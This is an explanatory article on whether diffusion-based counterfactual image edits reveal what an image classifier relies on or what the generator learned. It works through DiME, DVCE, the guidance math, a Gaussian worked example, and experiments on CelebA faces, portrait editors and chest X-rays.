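# Do diffusion counterfactual edits show what the classifier uses, or what the diffusion model has learned?

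## How does a diffusion model edit an image to change a classifier's answer?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as "horse" or "zebra". The network has millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which parts of a picture led to the label. One way to find out is to change the picture until the label changes, then look at what is different. Since 2022, many researchers have used diffusion models, the type of image generator used in systems such as Stable Diffusion, to make these changes.

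For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a brown-haired woman in her thirties "young". A diffusion model, guided by the classifier, then edits the photograph until the classifier's answer is "old". The woman now has wrinkles and grey hair. The classifier may use both to judge age. Or the wrinkles alone may have changed its answer, and the diffusion model may have added grey hair because the two tend to occur together in the photographs it learned from. The edited photograph looks the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether the grey hair reflects what the classifier uses or what the diffusion model has learned.

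Documented cases support both answers. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024), which is about photo editing in general rather than explaining a classifier, gives an example in which a naive edit to make a woman older also turns her into a man, because age and gender correlate in the data. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), which studies a model that estimates age in years, edits towards old age frequently added glasses. But hair and glasses can also affect a classifier's answer. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a face that a classifier still labelled "young" after an edit had aged it, and labelled "old" only when the edit also added grey hair or glasses. In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019), Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues used an older type of generator, held its young/old setting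 fixed and varied the others. Hair features had the largest effect on an age classifier's output.

The *target classifier* is the classifier whose decision the edit is supposed to explain. The *generator* is the model that produces the edited image, and its *generative prior* is what it has learned about which images and combinations of features are likely. A *side change* is a change to a feature other than the one the target class names, like the grey hair in the age edit. *Classifier reliance* on a feature is how much the target classifier's output changes when only that feature changes. The dispute is over whether side changes are evidence of classifier reliance.

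### What an edit has to achieve

A counterfactual edit changes an image so that the target classifier assigns it to another class. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) set three requirements. The edit must be valid, meaning that the classifier gives the new class a high probability. It must look like a natural image. It must also differ from the original no more than the new class requires, so an edit to the animal in a picture should leave the background alone. The *flip rate* is the share of edits that the target classifier assigns to the intended class.

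Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the same thing as an optimization problem. For an original image x, find the image x′ that solves

minimize d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M

Here d is a distance between images, f is the classifier's score (positive for the original class, negative for the other), and M is the set of realistic images. The classifier appears in only one condition. Nobody has a list of all realistic images, so in practice a generator has to stand in for M, which is how it influences the edited image.

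An adversarial example also changes a classifier's answer by altering the image slightly, but the change is a noise pattern that people cannot see or make sense of. Viewers cannot tell from it which features of a face or an animal the classifier has learned.

Requiring edits to look realistic therefore rules out noise patterns, and this is the reason for using a generator. The purpose is still to expose the features the classifier uses, and Bender and colleagues argue that an ugly edit that does this correctly is more useful than a good-looking one that doesn't. They are also wary of making edits small for its own sake. If a face is already near the border between "smiling" and "serious", a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand than a faint combination of unrelated pixels with the same effect.

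### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns by repairing images that its trainers have spoiled. Let x_0 be a clean photograph and ε a field of random noise of the same size, with an independent draw from a normal distribution for every pixel value. The spoiled version at step t is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t starts near 1 and falls to nearly 0 by the last step, on a schedule the designers fix in advance. When a_t is 0.5, the photograph and the noise have equal weights of about 0.71. The noise hides fine detail first and the coarse layout last.

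Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of its estimate of ε, given x_t and t, across the whole collection of photographs. Generating a new image reverses the noising process, starting from pure noise. Each step removes part of the noise the network estimates and adds a little fresh noise, until step 0. An *unconditional* diffusion model receives only the noisy image and the step number. A *conditional* one also receives a label or text that says what the image should contain.

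The denoising network also learns to estimate the *score* of the noisy images, which guidance relies on. The score is the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of images, and it gives the direction of pixel change that raises an image's probability fastest. If the clean image x_0 were known, x_t would follow a normal distribution with mean √a_t · x_0 and variance 1 − a_t, and the gradient of its log density would be −ε / √(1 − a_t). The network is not given x_0, so squared-error training pushes its output towards the average of ε over all the clean images that could have produced x_t. Dividing this average by −√(1 − a_t) gives exactly the score of the noisy images at step t. The generative prior therefore acts through each denoising step, which moves the picture towards what is likely in the training photographs.

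### Two terms, one from each model

Suppose one wants images of a class y, say "old", and has an unconditional generator and a classifier. Bayes' theorem gives p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x) / p(y). Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to the image. The term p(y) does not depend on the image and drops out, which leaves

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log p(y|x)

The first term on the right comes from the generator. It moves the pixels towards likelier photographs and contains nothing about age. The second term comes from the classifier and moves the pixels towards a higher output for "old". Steering the denoising with such a gradient is called *guidance*. The theorem gives s = 1, but practitioners adjust s, and a larger value gives the classifier more weight.

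In practice, each denoising step draws the next image from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the generator, and guidance shifts that mean by the classifier's gradient times the step's variance. Augustin and colleagues point out that this shift is an approximation. It holds if the steering function has low curvature, which is hard to verify once the designer has added a distance penalty and other terms to the classifier. The generator's and classifier's contributions also add up only within a single step. The generator's next contribution depends on how the classifier has just changed the image, so the finished edit can't be divided into a part from each model.

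### DiME, step by step

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, the procedure that most later work extends or reacts against. DiME uses one unconditional diffusion model of faces, which doesn't need retraining for a new target classifier.

DiME starts from the photograph instead of pure noise. It adds noise only up to step 60 of the generator's 200, to preserve the photograph's coarse structure. Step 60 is a compromise between changing the classifier's answer and staying close to the original. In a test on a small validation set, the flip rate rose from 92.4% when starting from step 50 to 97.9% from step 60 and 99.7% from step 70, but the edits also moved further from the original.

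Then the denoising starts, and with it a difficulty. Ordinary classifiers learn from clean photographs and give poor gradients on noisy ones. Earlier work on guided generation trained a special classifier on noisy images, but that is no help to someone who wants to explain a classifier that already exists. DiME gets round this by making a detour at every step. It lets the generator denoise the current image all the way down, without guidance, and applies the classifier to the clean result. The detour is worth a great deal: when Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier directly to the noisy image, the flip rate was 19.7%. When they took the gradient at the original photograph every time, ignoring the edits made so far, it was 70.0%. (They also ran the generator with no guidance at all, for reference.)

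DiME computes a loss on the clean estimate from three terms. The classification term falls as the classifier's output for the target class rises. The perceptual term penalizes differences from the original photograph in the internal features of a standard image-recognition network, and the third term is a small penalty on pixel differences. Computing the exact gradient with respect to the noisy image would mean backpropagating through all the denoising steps that produced the clean estimate, which takes too much memory. DiME instead computes the gradient with respect to the clean estimate and multiplies it by 1/√a_t, a factor that follows from the noising formula if the noise is treated as fixed. The scaled gradient shifts the mean of the next denoising step, and the cycle repeats until step 0.

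If the finished image fails to change the classifier's answer, DiME starts again with stronger guidance, raising the weight on the classification loss from 8 to 10 and then to 15, after which it stops. The flip rate was 80.1% at a fixed weight of 8, 88.0% at 10 and 97.7% at 15. With retries, most edits use the lowest weight, and only images that fail at 8 and 10 get the highest. Strong guidance can make edits harder to interpret because it can add noise that the generator has not learned to handle. The generator then produces artefacts, which may happen to match patterns the classifier responds to.

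Each edit is slow because it takes about 1,800 passes through the generator. The detour from step 60 takes about 60 passes, the next about 59, and so on. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, puts the time at 163 seconds per edit.

### CelebA and the use of oracles

Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 yes/no attributes such as "smiling", "young", "male", "wearing lipstick" and "grey hair". Much of the research on counterfactual edits uses CelebA or its higher-resolution version, CelebA-HQ. Many of the attributes are correlated, so a generator that has learned the collection well has learned those correlations too.

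DiME changed the classifier's answer in 97.6% of smile edits and 98.9% of age edits, but keeping the person recognizable was harder when editing age. The researchers guessed, but did not test, that this is because a smile is confined to one region of the face, while the signs of age are spread across all of it, as are the classifier's gradients for age.

Their appendix contains a good example of inferring what a classifier uses from what an edit changes. Edits from "male" to "female" added heavy make-up and lipstick, and the researchers suspected that the classifier mainly relies on these to recognize women. They may well be right, but the generator learned from CelebA, where make-up and the label "female" go together, so the make-up could also come from the generator.

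Researchers count unintended changes over thousands of images using an *oracle*, a separate trained classifier that predicts which features or classes an edited image shows. For DiME, the oracle was a face-recognition network further trained on CelebA's 40 attributes. According to its predictions, a smile edit changed 3.72 attributes on average and an age edit changed 3.13. These counts normally include the intended attribute.

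These figures deserve some caution because the oracle learned from the same correlated labels. If it associates grey hair with age, it may label the hair as changed when only the skin has changed. Jeanneret and colleagues dispute the usual assumption that an oracle can detect each attribute in a standard dataset independently of the others, which is partly why they proposed another measure, Correlation Difference. An oracle can also share the target classifier's weaknesses. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* retrained every layer of its oracle because a noise pattern that fools one network can also fool another that shares layers with it.

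### DVCE and the generator without labels

Augustin and colleagues published their method, DVCE, in the same year and designed it for ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes. DVCE noises the image to step 100 of 200. Instead of using DiME's longer procedure, it solves the noising formula for x_0, using the network's current estimate of the noise, to get a rough clean image in a single pass. It rescales the classifier's gradient and the distance penalty so that the same settings work across images and classifiers. For ordinary classifiers, it also uses a second, adversarially robust classifier to clean up the gradient. In a user study, 20 participants found meaningful changes in 62.0% of the edits and judged 34.7% of the edits realistic.

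DVCE uses an unconditional generator so that "all class-conditional features are introduced by the classifier that we want to explain". Augustin and colleagues criticize an earlier method on the same ground, because its generator was class-conditional and might have introduced a bias. A generator trained with the label "zebra" could add stripes whether or not the classifier uses them. An unconditional generator receives no label directing it toward zebras, so the initial push toward one has to come from the classifier.

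It is less clear what other changes come with that push. The ImageNet generator never received the label "zebra", but it learned from photographs of zebras and the grassland around them. Similarly, a face generator trained without age labels has still learned which hair usually goes with which skin. Leaving out the labels removes one way the generator could favour a class, but the correlations between features remain.

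### What researchers use now

Recent comparisons use DiME and DVCE mostly as baselines. Their first successors combined the same two components in different ways. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, attack the classifier as if making an adversarial example, and pass the changes through partial noising and denoising to filter out the meaningless ones. Many of their young-to-old edits suggested that a frown could change the classifier's answer, so they tried frowning in real life, and the answer changed. Schrodi, Farid and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, moved the procedure from pixels to a compressed representation of the image.

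Work in 2025 and 2026 has mainly tried to make edits faster and keep them local, with some attention to which features an edit may change. Bender and colleagues run the search on a smoothed copy of the classifier to avoid quirks that do not represent its general behaviour. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for changing features that correlate with the label without causing it. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the edit to regions selected using the classifier's gradients. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the generator through named concepts that a user can switch on and off. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) refines the image repeatedly at a single noise level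 instead of descending through several, and produces a thousand small face edits in a little over six minutes.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also measured how well the two terms of the guidance rule agree in *CLEAR*, the newest of these methods. CLEAR uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network directly outputs the direction the image should move, so they could compare the generator's direction with the classifier's push at every step. The two often opposed each other in all the tasks they tried, and more often towards the end of an edit. Removing the opposing part of the classifier's push lowered the flip rate for smile edits from 99.6% to 95.6%. Keeping all of it made the images less realistic and raised the average number of changed attributes from 1.30 to 2.16. CLEAR keeps between 83% and 89% of the opposing part. The classifier and the generator were the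 same in all three versions, so the extra changed attributes came from the rule for combining them.

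## Why can an edit change features that the classifier ignores?

The guidance rule adds up two gradients, and practical methods add a third that holds the edit near the original photograph. In terms of probabilities, the three multiply. For an original image x and a target class y, a guided edit x′ is roughly a draw from

q(x′) ∝ p(x′) · p(y|x′)^s · exp(−d(x, x′))

The prior p(x′), the classifier's output p(y|x′) and the strength s are the same as in the guidance rule, and d is the distance from the original, including any weight the designer gives it. Methods that search for a single best image try to maximize the same expression. Only the middle factor comes from the classifier.

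In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) edited CelebA faces to add glasses, then removed the classifier's factor and the distance penalty one at a time. The classifier's average confidence in "glasses" was 99.5% with neither removed and 49.9% without the classifier's factor. Removing the distance penalty raised the average distance from the original from 0.6 to 4.7, but removing the classifier's factor left it at 0.6. Each average covers only 16 images, and the method starts from pure noise, so the generator has to rebuild the whole face. Still, a large change in pixels is not evidence that the classifier caused it.

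### A classifier that looks only at wrinkles

Suppose that in the training photographs every old face has wrinkles and no young face does. Grey hair appears in 60% of the old faces and 10% of the young ones. The target classifier uses only wrinkles. The original photograph shows a young woman with brown hair.

For any given skin, the classifier's factor is the same whether the hair is grey or brown, so it cancels out of the odds between the two, which depend only on the prior. If the generator redraws the hair freely, the chance of grey hair is 10% while the skin is smooth and 60% once the classifier has brought in wrinkles. Stronger guidance makes the wrinkles more certain but doesn't change the 60%. The classifier therefore caused the change of hair indirectly, by bringing in wrinkles, but would have given the same answer with brown hair.

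If a distance penalty multiplies the odds of a hair change by e^−2, or about 0.135, the odds of grey hair with smooth skin fall from 0.11 to 0.015, a chance of about 1.5%. With wrinkles, they fall from 1.5 to 0.20, a chance of about 17%. The odds with wrinkles are still 13.5 times the odds with smooth skin.

A search for the single best image responds more abruptly to the penalty. Without a penalty, it always makes the hair grey, because a wrinkled face is more likely to have grey hair than brown. With the e^−2 penalty, it always leaves the hair brown. It switches when the penalty multiplies the odds of grey hair by two thirds. A researcher using the same two models could therefore see the hair change in every edit or in none, depending on the penalty.

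### The same effect with continuous features

Let two numbers describe a face, one for wrinkles and one for greyness of hair. In the training photographs they follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Their covariance matrix Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. Let the logarithm of the classifier's output rise in a straight line with wrinkles and ignore hair, so that its gradient is g = (1, 0). If the distance penalty is λ/2 times the squared distance, the logarithm of the three-factor formula is, up to a constant,

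−½ (x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ) + s · gᵀx′ − (λ/2) · |x′ − x|²

Setting its gradient to zero gives the likeliest edit, which is also the average one because the whole expression is Gaussian:

x′ = (Σ⁻¹ + λI)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹μ + λx + s·g)

With s = 0, the same formula gives the edit that the generator would make unguided. Subtracting it leaves

guided edit − unguided edit = s · (Σ⁻¹ + λI)⁻¹ g

At λ = 0 the edit points along (1, 0.6), so each unit of added wrinkles brings 0.6 units of grey hair. The direction is about (1, 0.37) at λ = 1 and about (1, 0.08) at λ = 10. For a correlation ρ, the amount of grey hair added per unit of wrinkles is ρ / (1 + λ(1 − ρ²)), which stays nonzero for any finite penalty. The guidance strength s changes the length of the edit but not its direction.

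### What subtracting the unguided edit removes

An *unguided control* is the same noising and denoising run without the classifier. It shows drift, the change the generator would have made to the face anyway.

Suppose a young person who went grey early has wrinkles at −1 and greyness at +1, where the average face has 0 for both. At λ = 1, the generator alone raises wrinkles by 0.71 and lowers greyness by 0.71, because the combination is rare in its training photographs. Comparing the finished edit with the original would confuse this change with the effect of guidance. Subtracting the unguided edit removes it. The remaining change is about 0.45 in wrinkles and 0.16 in greyness for each unit of s, even though the classifier ignores greyness.

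In the example with percentages, subtracting 1.5 from 17 leaves about 15 percentage points of grey hair, even though the classifier doesn't use hair. An unguided control can show that the hair would have stayed brown without the classifier, but not whether the classifier responds to hair.

### One edit, many pairs of models

The three-factor formula contains the prior and the classifier only as a product. If one prior favours grey hair on wrinkled faces twice as much as another, and the classifier's factor favours it half as much, the edits are the same. In the Gaussian case at λ = 0, very different pairs lead to one direction:

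| Correlation the generator has learned | Classifier's gradient (wrinkles, grey hair) | Direction of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| 0 | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0.6) |
| 0.9 | (1, −0.65) | (1, 0.6) |
| 0.6 | (1, −0.6) | (1, 0) |

In the third row, the edit adds grey hair even though the classifier treats it as evidence of youth. In the last row, the classifier responds to hair, but the edit does not change it.

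The unguided control can't show whether the classifier uses hair, because a classifier that uses it can produce the same results as one that ignores it. Suppose we replace both models in the example of the young woman with brown hair. The new generator has learned that 10% of faces have grey hair, whatever their skin. The new classifier gives "old" a probability of 0.99 for a wrinkled face with grey hair, 0.763 for a wrinkled face with brown hair, and almost zero for a smooth face. At s = 10, the difference between the first two probabilities multiplies the odds of grey hair by (0.99/0.763)^10, or about 13.5, the same factor that the first generator's prior supplied. Guided edits again have grey hair 60% of the time, or 17% with the penalty, and unguided ones again have it 10% of the time, or 1.5% with the penalty. Every wrinkled face also flips the answer under either classifier.

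The same problem affects an example that Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) use to support counterfactual edits in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*. They imagine a dataset where all circles are twice as large as the squares, so a classifier might learn size instead of shape. A heat map of important pixels can't show which one it learned. They argue that a counterfactual edit would reveal a reliance on size by producing larger squares. But the dataset contains no large squares, so a generator that has learned it well will turn a small square into a large circle, whether the classifier uses size or shape.

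A viewer can't tell from an edited image alone which of the changed features the classifier uses. Anyone who can run the classifier can test a feature such as hair by giving it a face on which only the hair has changed.

### The image manifold

The same paper contains the closest published theory, though for other kinds of generator. Dombrowski and colleagues encode the photograph as a vector z of latent numbers, from which the generator can rebuild it. They then change z step by step to raise the classifier's output f. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to z, the chain rule says that a small step changes the image along

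J Jᵀ ∇f

An adversarial attack moves the image along ∇f. The edit differs only in that it multiplies ∇f by J Jᵀ, a matrix determined by the generator. For a linear generator fed with standard Gaussian noise, J Jᵀ equals Σ, so the step points along (1, 0.6), as in the example without a distance penalty.

Their theorems assume that real images lie close to a thin, curved sheet, the *data manifold*, within the space of all possible pixel values. For a well-trained normalizing flow, a generator that can run exactly in reverse, J Jᵀ shrinks movements off the sheet towards zero as the sheet gets thinner. A similar result holds for two other generators, autoencoders and GANs, under stronger assumptions. The researchers also tested the procedure on points along a three-dimensional spiral. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median final distance from the spiral was 0.01 when the search changed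 z and 2.34 when it changed the points directly.

This explains well why such edits show changes people can recognize, but it covers only movement off the sheet. Wrinkles and grey hair both lie along the sheet. There, J Jᵀ still multiplies the classifier's gradient by what the generator has learned about which features vary together, so the same multiplication that removes the noise also adds the grey hair.

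*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses nearly the same procedure and describes it as essentially an adversarial example on the data manifold. It leaves out the distance penalty because the weight is hard to choose and because a penalty on pixels rules out legitimate broad changes, such as different lighting. Both reasons are fair, but in the Gaussian example, dropping the penalty gives the prior its full effect of 0.6.

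### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists had already encountered this matrix when interpreting linear classifiers trained on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why a recording channel can get a large weight without carrying the signal of interest, although many neuroscientists had taken a large weight to mean that it does. Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), even though the second channel contains no brain signal.

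To fix this, they convert the weights w into a *pattern*, the covariance of each input with the classifier's output. The pattern is proportional to Σw, and here it is (1, 0). Weights and patterns agree in general only when the inputs are uncorrelated.

At λ = 0 the edit also points along Σ times the classifier's gradient, so a free edit displays the pattern. It changes what varies together with the classifier's output in the training photographs. How much the classifier relies on a feature corresponds to that feature's weight. The pattern is the right answer for a neuroscientist who wants to know where in the brain a signal appears, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what a classifier uses. It can include grey hair, which has a weight of zero, and it can miss a feature with a large weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the weights are (1, 2) and the pattern is (1,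 0), so an edit along the pattern would not change the input with the larger weight.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest that in photographs, lighting and weather can act like the heartbeat channel. A classifier that judges hair colour may have to correct for the light, yet an edit that turns the hair grey could leave the light as it was. So when an edit leaves a feature unchanged, that is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. They also question what "using a feature" means in such cases, since the same weights cancel noise when the inputs are correlated and pool separate evidence when they are independent. That doubt about the everyday phrase is reasonable, but changing one input at a time still gives a definite answer, and by that test the classifier relies on the heartbeat channel.

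### The price of staying close

A strong distance penalty cut the hair change from 0.6 to 0.08, but it also pushes the edit in the direction of an adversarial attack. As λ grows, (Σ⁻¹ + λI)⁻¹ approaches 1/λ times the identity matrix, so the prior adds almost nothing and the edit follows the classifier's gradient, as an adversarial attack does.

The two-feature example doesn't show the danger, because real faces have both wrinkles and grey hair. Photographs also have many directions in which they hardly vary, such as fine noise patterns. The matrix multiplies movement along a direction of variance v (strictly, along an eigenvector of Σ) by v / (1 + λv). At λ = 0, a natural feature of variance 1 therefore gets 1,000 times as much of the classifier's push as a noise pattern of variance 0.001. At λ = 10 it gets 92 times as much, and at λ = 1,000 only twice as much. A classifier that is sensitive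 to thousands of such noise patterns may then change its answer because of them. The penalty also shortens the edit, so adding the same wrinkles takes about 11 times as much guidance at λ = 10 as at λ = 0.

On CelebA faces, Vaeth and colleagues measured a distance of 0.1 between the adversarial images and the originals, compared with 0.6 for the edits with glasses. The adversarial images needed 1.1 more bits per pixel value to encode than the originals, and the edits needed 0.4 fewer, according to the generator's likelihood estimates.

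Even an edit that stays on the manifold can mislead. The classifier quirks that Bender and colleagues smooth out also occur among realistic images, and the smallest edit that flips the classifier's answer may exploit one of them. Such an edit could involve no grey hair and still provide little evidence of how the classifier generally judges age.

### Where real diffusion models depart from the Gaussian case

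No single covariance matrix Σ describes all real faces. Grey hair and wrinkles may be strongly correlated among people in their sixties but hardly at all among teenagers, and a long edit passes through regions with different correlations. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) addresses this by computing patterns locally, approximating the classifier with a linear one around a given input and taking covariances over similar training examples. In the paper's test problem, one feature carries only noise that it shares with two others. The classifier's gradient gives that feature some importance at almost every point, while the local pattern gives it none. So weights and patterns still differ in nonlinear models, but how much they differ depends on the input.

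The manifold results are also local, since Dombrowski and colleagues' formula holds only for small steps. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) warns that gradient steps through z can leave the region the training data cover, so that the generator has to extrapolate. According to *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), distances and directions in z also don't match those among the images. The theorems do not cover diffusion models, whose latent space usually has as many dimensions as the image. Bender and colleagues argue that passing the classifier's gradient back through the denoising steps suppresses the part that points off the manifold, which would be the same effect, but they give no theorem.

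If the generator denoised perfectly, partial noising would fit the formula, because starting from the noisy image at step t would act as a distance penalty with λ = a_t / (1 − a_t), centred on a rescaled noisy copy of the original. At a_t = 0.5 this gives λ = 1, and at a_t = 0.91 about 10. But the noise is added to pixels, and features cover different numbers of pixels. Hair colour covers a large area and survives noise that wipes out wrinkles, so it should be better protected than a single λ suggests, while lipstick or thin-rimmed glasses should be less protected. Methods also differ in how they keep the edit close to the original. DiME and DVCE add noise once, at the start, while *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* adds it to the current edit in every round, and so needs a separate penalty to stay near the original. Vaeth and colleagues start from pure noise and rely entirely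 on the penalty to keep the edit close.

Guidance in practice is approximate too. DiME replaces the derivatives of the generator with a single number, so if the classifier ignores hair, its push at any one step doesn't include hair. The hair still changes because the remaining denoising steps adjust it to match the new wrinkles. In the Gaussian case, a push on wrinkles alone at a_t = 0.5 ends up as (1, 0.37) in the finished image, and the same push at a_t = 0.91 ends up as (1, 0.08). Early pushes therefore cause more side changes than late ones, and the total depends on how a method spreads its guidance over the steps. Vaeth and colleagues also use Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales the push separately for each pixel value, which changes the push's direction before the generator acts on it.

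## What evidence is there that edits carry the generator's correlations?

In theory, then, an edit can change features that the classifier ignores. Showing that this happens in practice is harder, because most published edits combine a classifier and a generator. The counts of changed attributes for DiME, for example, mix the effects of both models. Edits made without a target classifier are more informative, as are edits meant to produce a combination of features that rarely appears in the training photographs.

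### Beards on female faces

Hardly any female faces in CelebA have beards. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to female faces with two diffusion systems. In their own system, C-VCE, a layer of the denoising network predicts named concepts from the noisy image. The user sets "beard" to 1, and the rest of the network denoises the image using that value. The other system, L-DVCE, runs the DVCE procedure on a compressed representation of the image, guided by an external classifier. According to the classifier that scored the results, L-DVCE added a beard in 74.83% of cases and C-VCE in 1.27%.

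C-VCE's flip rate in the paper's main comparison on CelebA was 97.88%, against 99.84% for L-DVCE, so it is not a weak editor in general. It probably failed with beards because it learned to denoise photographs with their true labels attached, and almost none of them combined "beard" with "female". Its edited images differed from the originals by an average pixel difference of 0.0182, slightly more than the 0.0156 in the main comparison, but the edits hardly ever added a beard.

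A learned prior can therefore suppress an edit almost entirely, or guidance can override the prior, depending on the method and its settings. Suppose a generator's odds of putting a beard on a female face are one in a million, and a classifier's output for "beard" is 0.99 with a beard and 0.01 without one. In the three-factor formula, each unit of guidance strength s then multiplies the odds by 99. With the same two models and no distance penalty, the chance of a beard is about 1% at s = 2, 49% at s = 3 and 99% at s = 4.

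Overriding the prior makes edits less realistic. Oueslati and colleagues found that L-DVCE's beards often looked pasted on. When they raised its guidance until every edit succeeded, their measure of unrealistic detail rose from 11.65 to more than 24. They regard C-VCE's failure to add beards as a strength because its images stay consistent with the data. But this failure is a drawback for explaining a classifier, because the classifier could respond strongly to beards on women and the edits would never show it.

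The experiment doesn't isolate how a generator affects the explanation of an external classifier, because C-VCE's concept predictor is part of the generator and is learned together with it. C-VCE also uses a classifier's gradients to choose which regions of the image may change, and a badly placed region could also prevent a beard from appearing. A better test would use one external classifier and two generators that differ only in how many bearded women their training photographs contain.

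Oueslati and colleagues also used C-VCE to change faces from female to male. The edits removed make-up but kept the length of the hair. The researchers attribute this to CelebA, which includes men with long hair, while make-up is more closely tied to gender. They don't count how often this happened, but the observation supports the suspicion that the make-up in DiME's male-to-female edits came from the generator. In C-VCE the classifier's gradients only limit where the image may change, so the removal of make-up came from the generator.

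### Age edits without a target classifier

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, measured unintended changes in age edits made without a target classifier. They trained a diffusion model on CelebA-HQ faces with the labels young, male and smiling. To edit a photograph, they ran the denoising backwards to find noise from which the model could rebuild it, then changed one label and denoised again.

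They strengthened the edits with *classifier-free guidance*. The network estimates the noise once with the labels and once without them, and a weight ω multiplies the difference between the two estimates. At ω = 1 the labels have their ordinary effect, and larger values exaggerate it. The standard form applies one weight to all the labels, including those not being edited. The researchers compared this with a version that gives the edited label its own weight.

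An oracle then scored 1,000 edited faces for each attribute. The results are AUC values. For smiling, the AUC is the chance that the oracle gives a higher smile score to a face that should be smiling than to one that should not, so 50% is no better than guessing. In the age edits they were:

| Weights in the age edit | Young | Male | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all labels | 62.3% | 95.7% | 87.5% |
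| 3 for all labels | 77.7% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 2.5 for age, 1 for the others | 85.1% | 85.9% | 83.4% |

Between the first row and the second, the AUC for smiling rose by 11 points although nobody had edited the smile. At a weight of 2, the age edit raised the AUC for smiling more than the AUC for age, by 10.2 points against 7.2. But a rising AUC means that existing traits became more pronounced, so smiling people smiled more broadly and serious people looked more serious. A learned correlation between age and smiling would instead have pushed all the aged faces in the same direction. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the effect to the guidance itself, which exaggerates every label at once.

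The last row looks more like a learned correlation. With extra weight on age alone, the AUC for gender fell by 9.8 points, so the oracle more often ranked faces wrongly by gender. The labels "male" and "young" have a correlation of −0.33 in this dataset, and a generator that has learned it should make some women look more like men as it ages them. In smile edits with the same weights, where the correlations are weaker, the AUC fell by only 4.3 points for gender and 3.4 for age. No target classifier can have caused the drop, but the oracle might have, if it tends to classify old faces as male. The AUC also doesn't show whether the edits made faces look more male or more female.

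In one of the paper's example images, an edit that should only have added a smile made the person look older and added glasses. Glasses were not among the three labels, so the guidance could not have exaggerated them directly. The diffusion model probably added them because it had learned a correlation between glasses and age.

### Skin tone in commercial-style editing

Similar changes occur in general-purpose editors that follow written instructions. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit on 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age. For each portrait, they gave each editor 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a cleaner or a wheelchair user, which produced 5,040 edits. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

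According to scores from two AI models, skin became lighter in 62% to 71% of the edits, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black portraits and 44% for White ones. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of edits to Indian portraits and 1% of those to White ones. There was no target classifier here either, so the changes came from the editors.

The figures for skin probably overstate the problem. Human raters scored 500 of the images and found an average lightening of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.46 to 0.64 from the AI judges. The human scores still differed by race. Since White portraits often became lighter too, some of the effect may be a general brightening of the picture. The changes of race are harder to explain by brightening. They became less common when the researchers described the person's features in the instruction, as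 we would expect if the editors fill in unspecified details with what is common in their training images. Only two of the 20 instructions concerned ageing, so these rates can't be used as estimates for age edits.

### Attribute amplification in medical images

The term *attribute amplification*, for the exaggeration of traits that nobody edited, comes from research on chest X-rays. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) used a variational autoencoder, a generator that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to edit each patient's sex, race or pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs). A predictor of pleural effusion had an AUC of 94.2% on real X-rays and 97.8% on X-rays in which only sex had been edited. Editing the disease raised the AUC for predicting race from 93.8% to 97.3%.

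The cause in this case is fairly certain. The generator had gone through an extra round of training to make its edits effective, which rewarded it when attribute predictors recognized all the intended labels, including the unedited ones. If a predictor gave a mild effusion a probability of 65%, this training pushed the probability towards 100% even when the edit concerned race. Without the extra training, the AUC for disease after a sex edit was 94.0%, almost the same as for real images.

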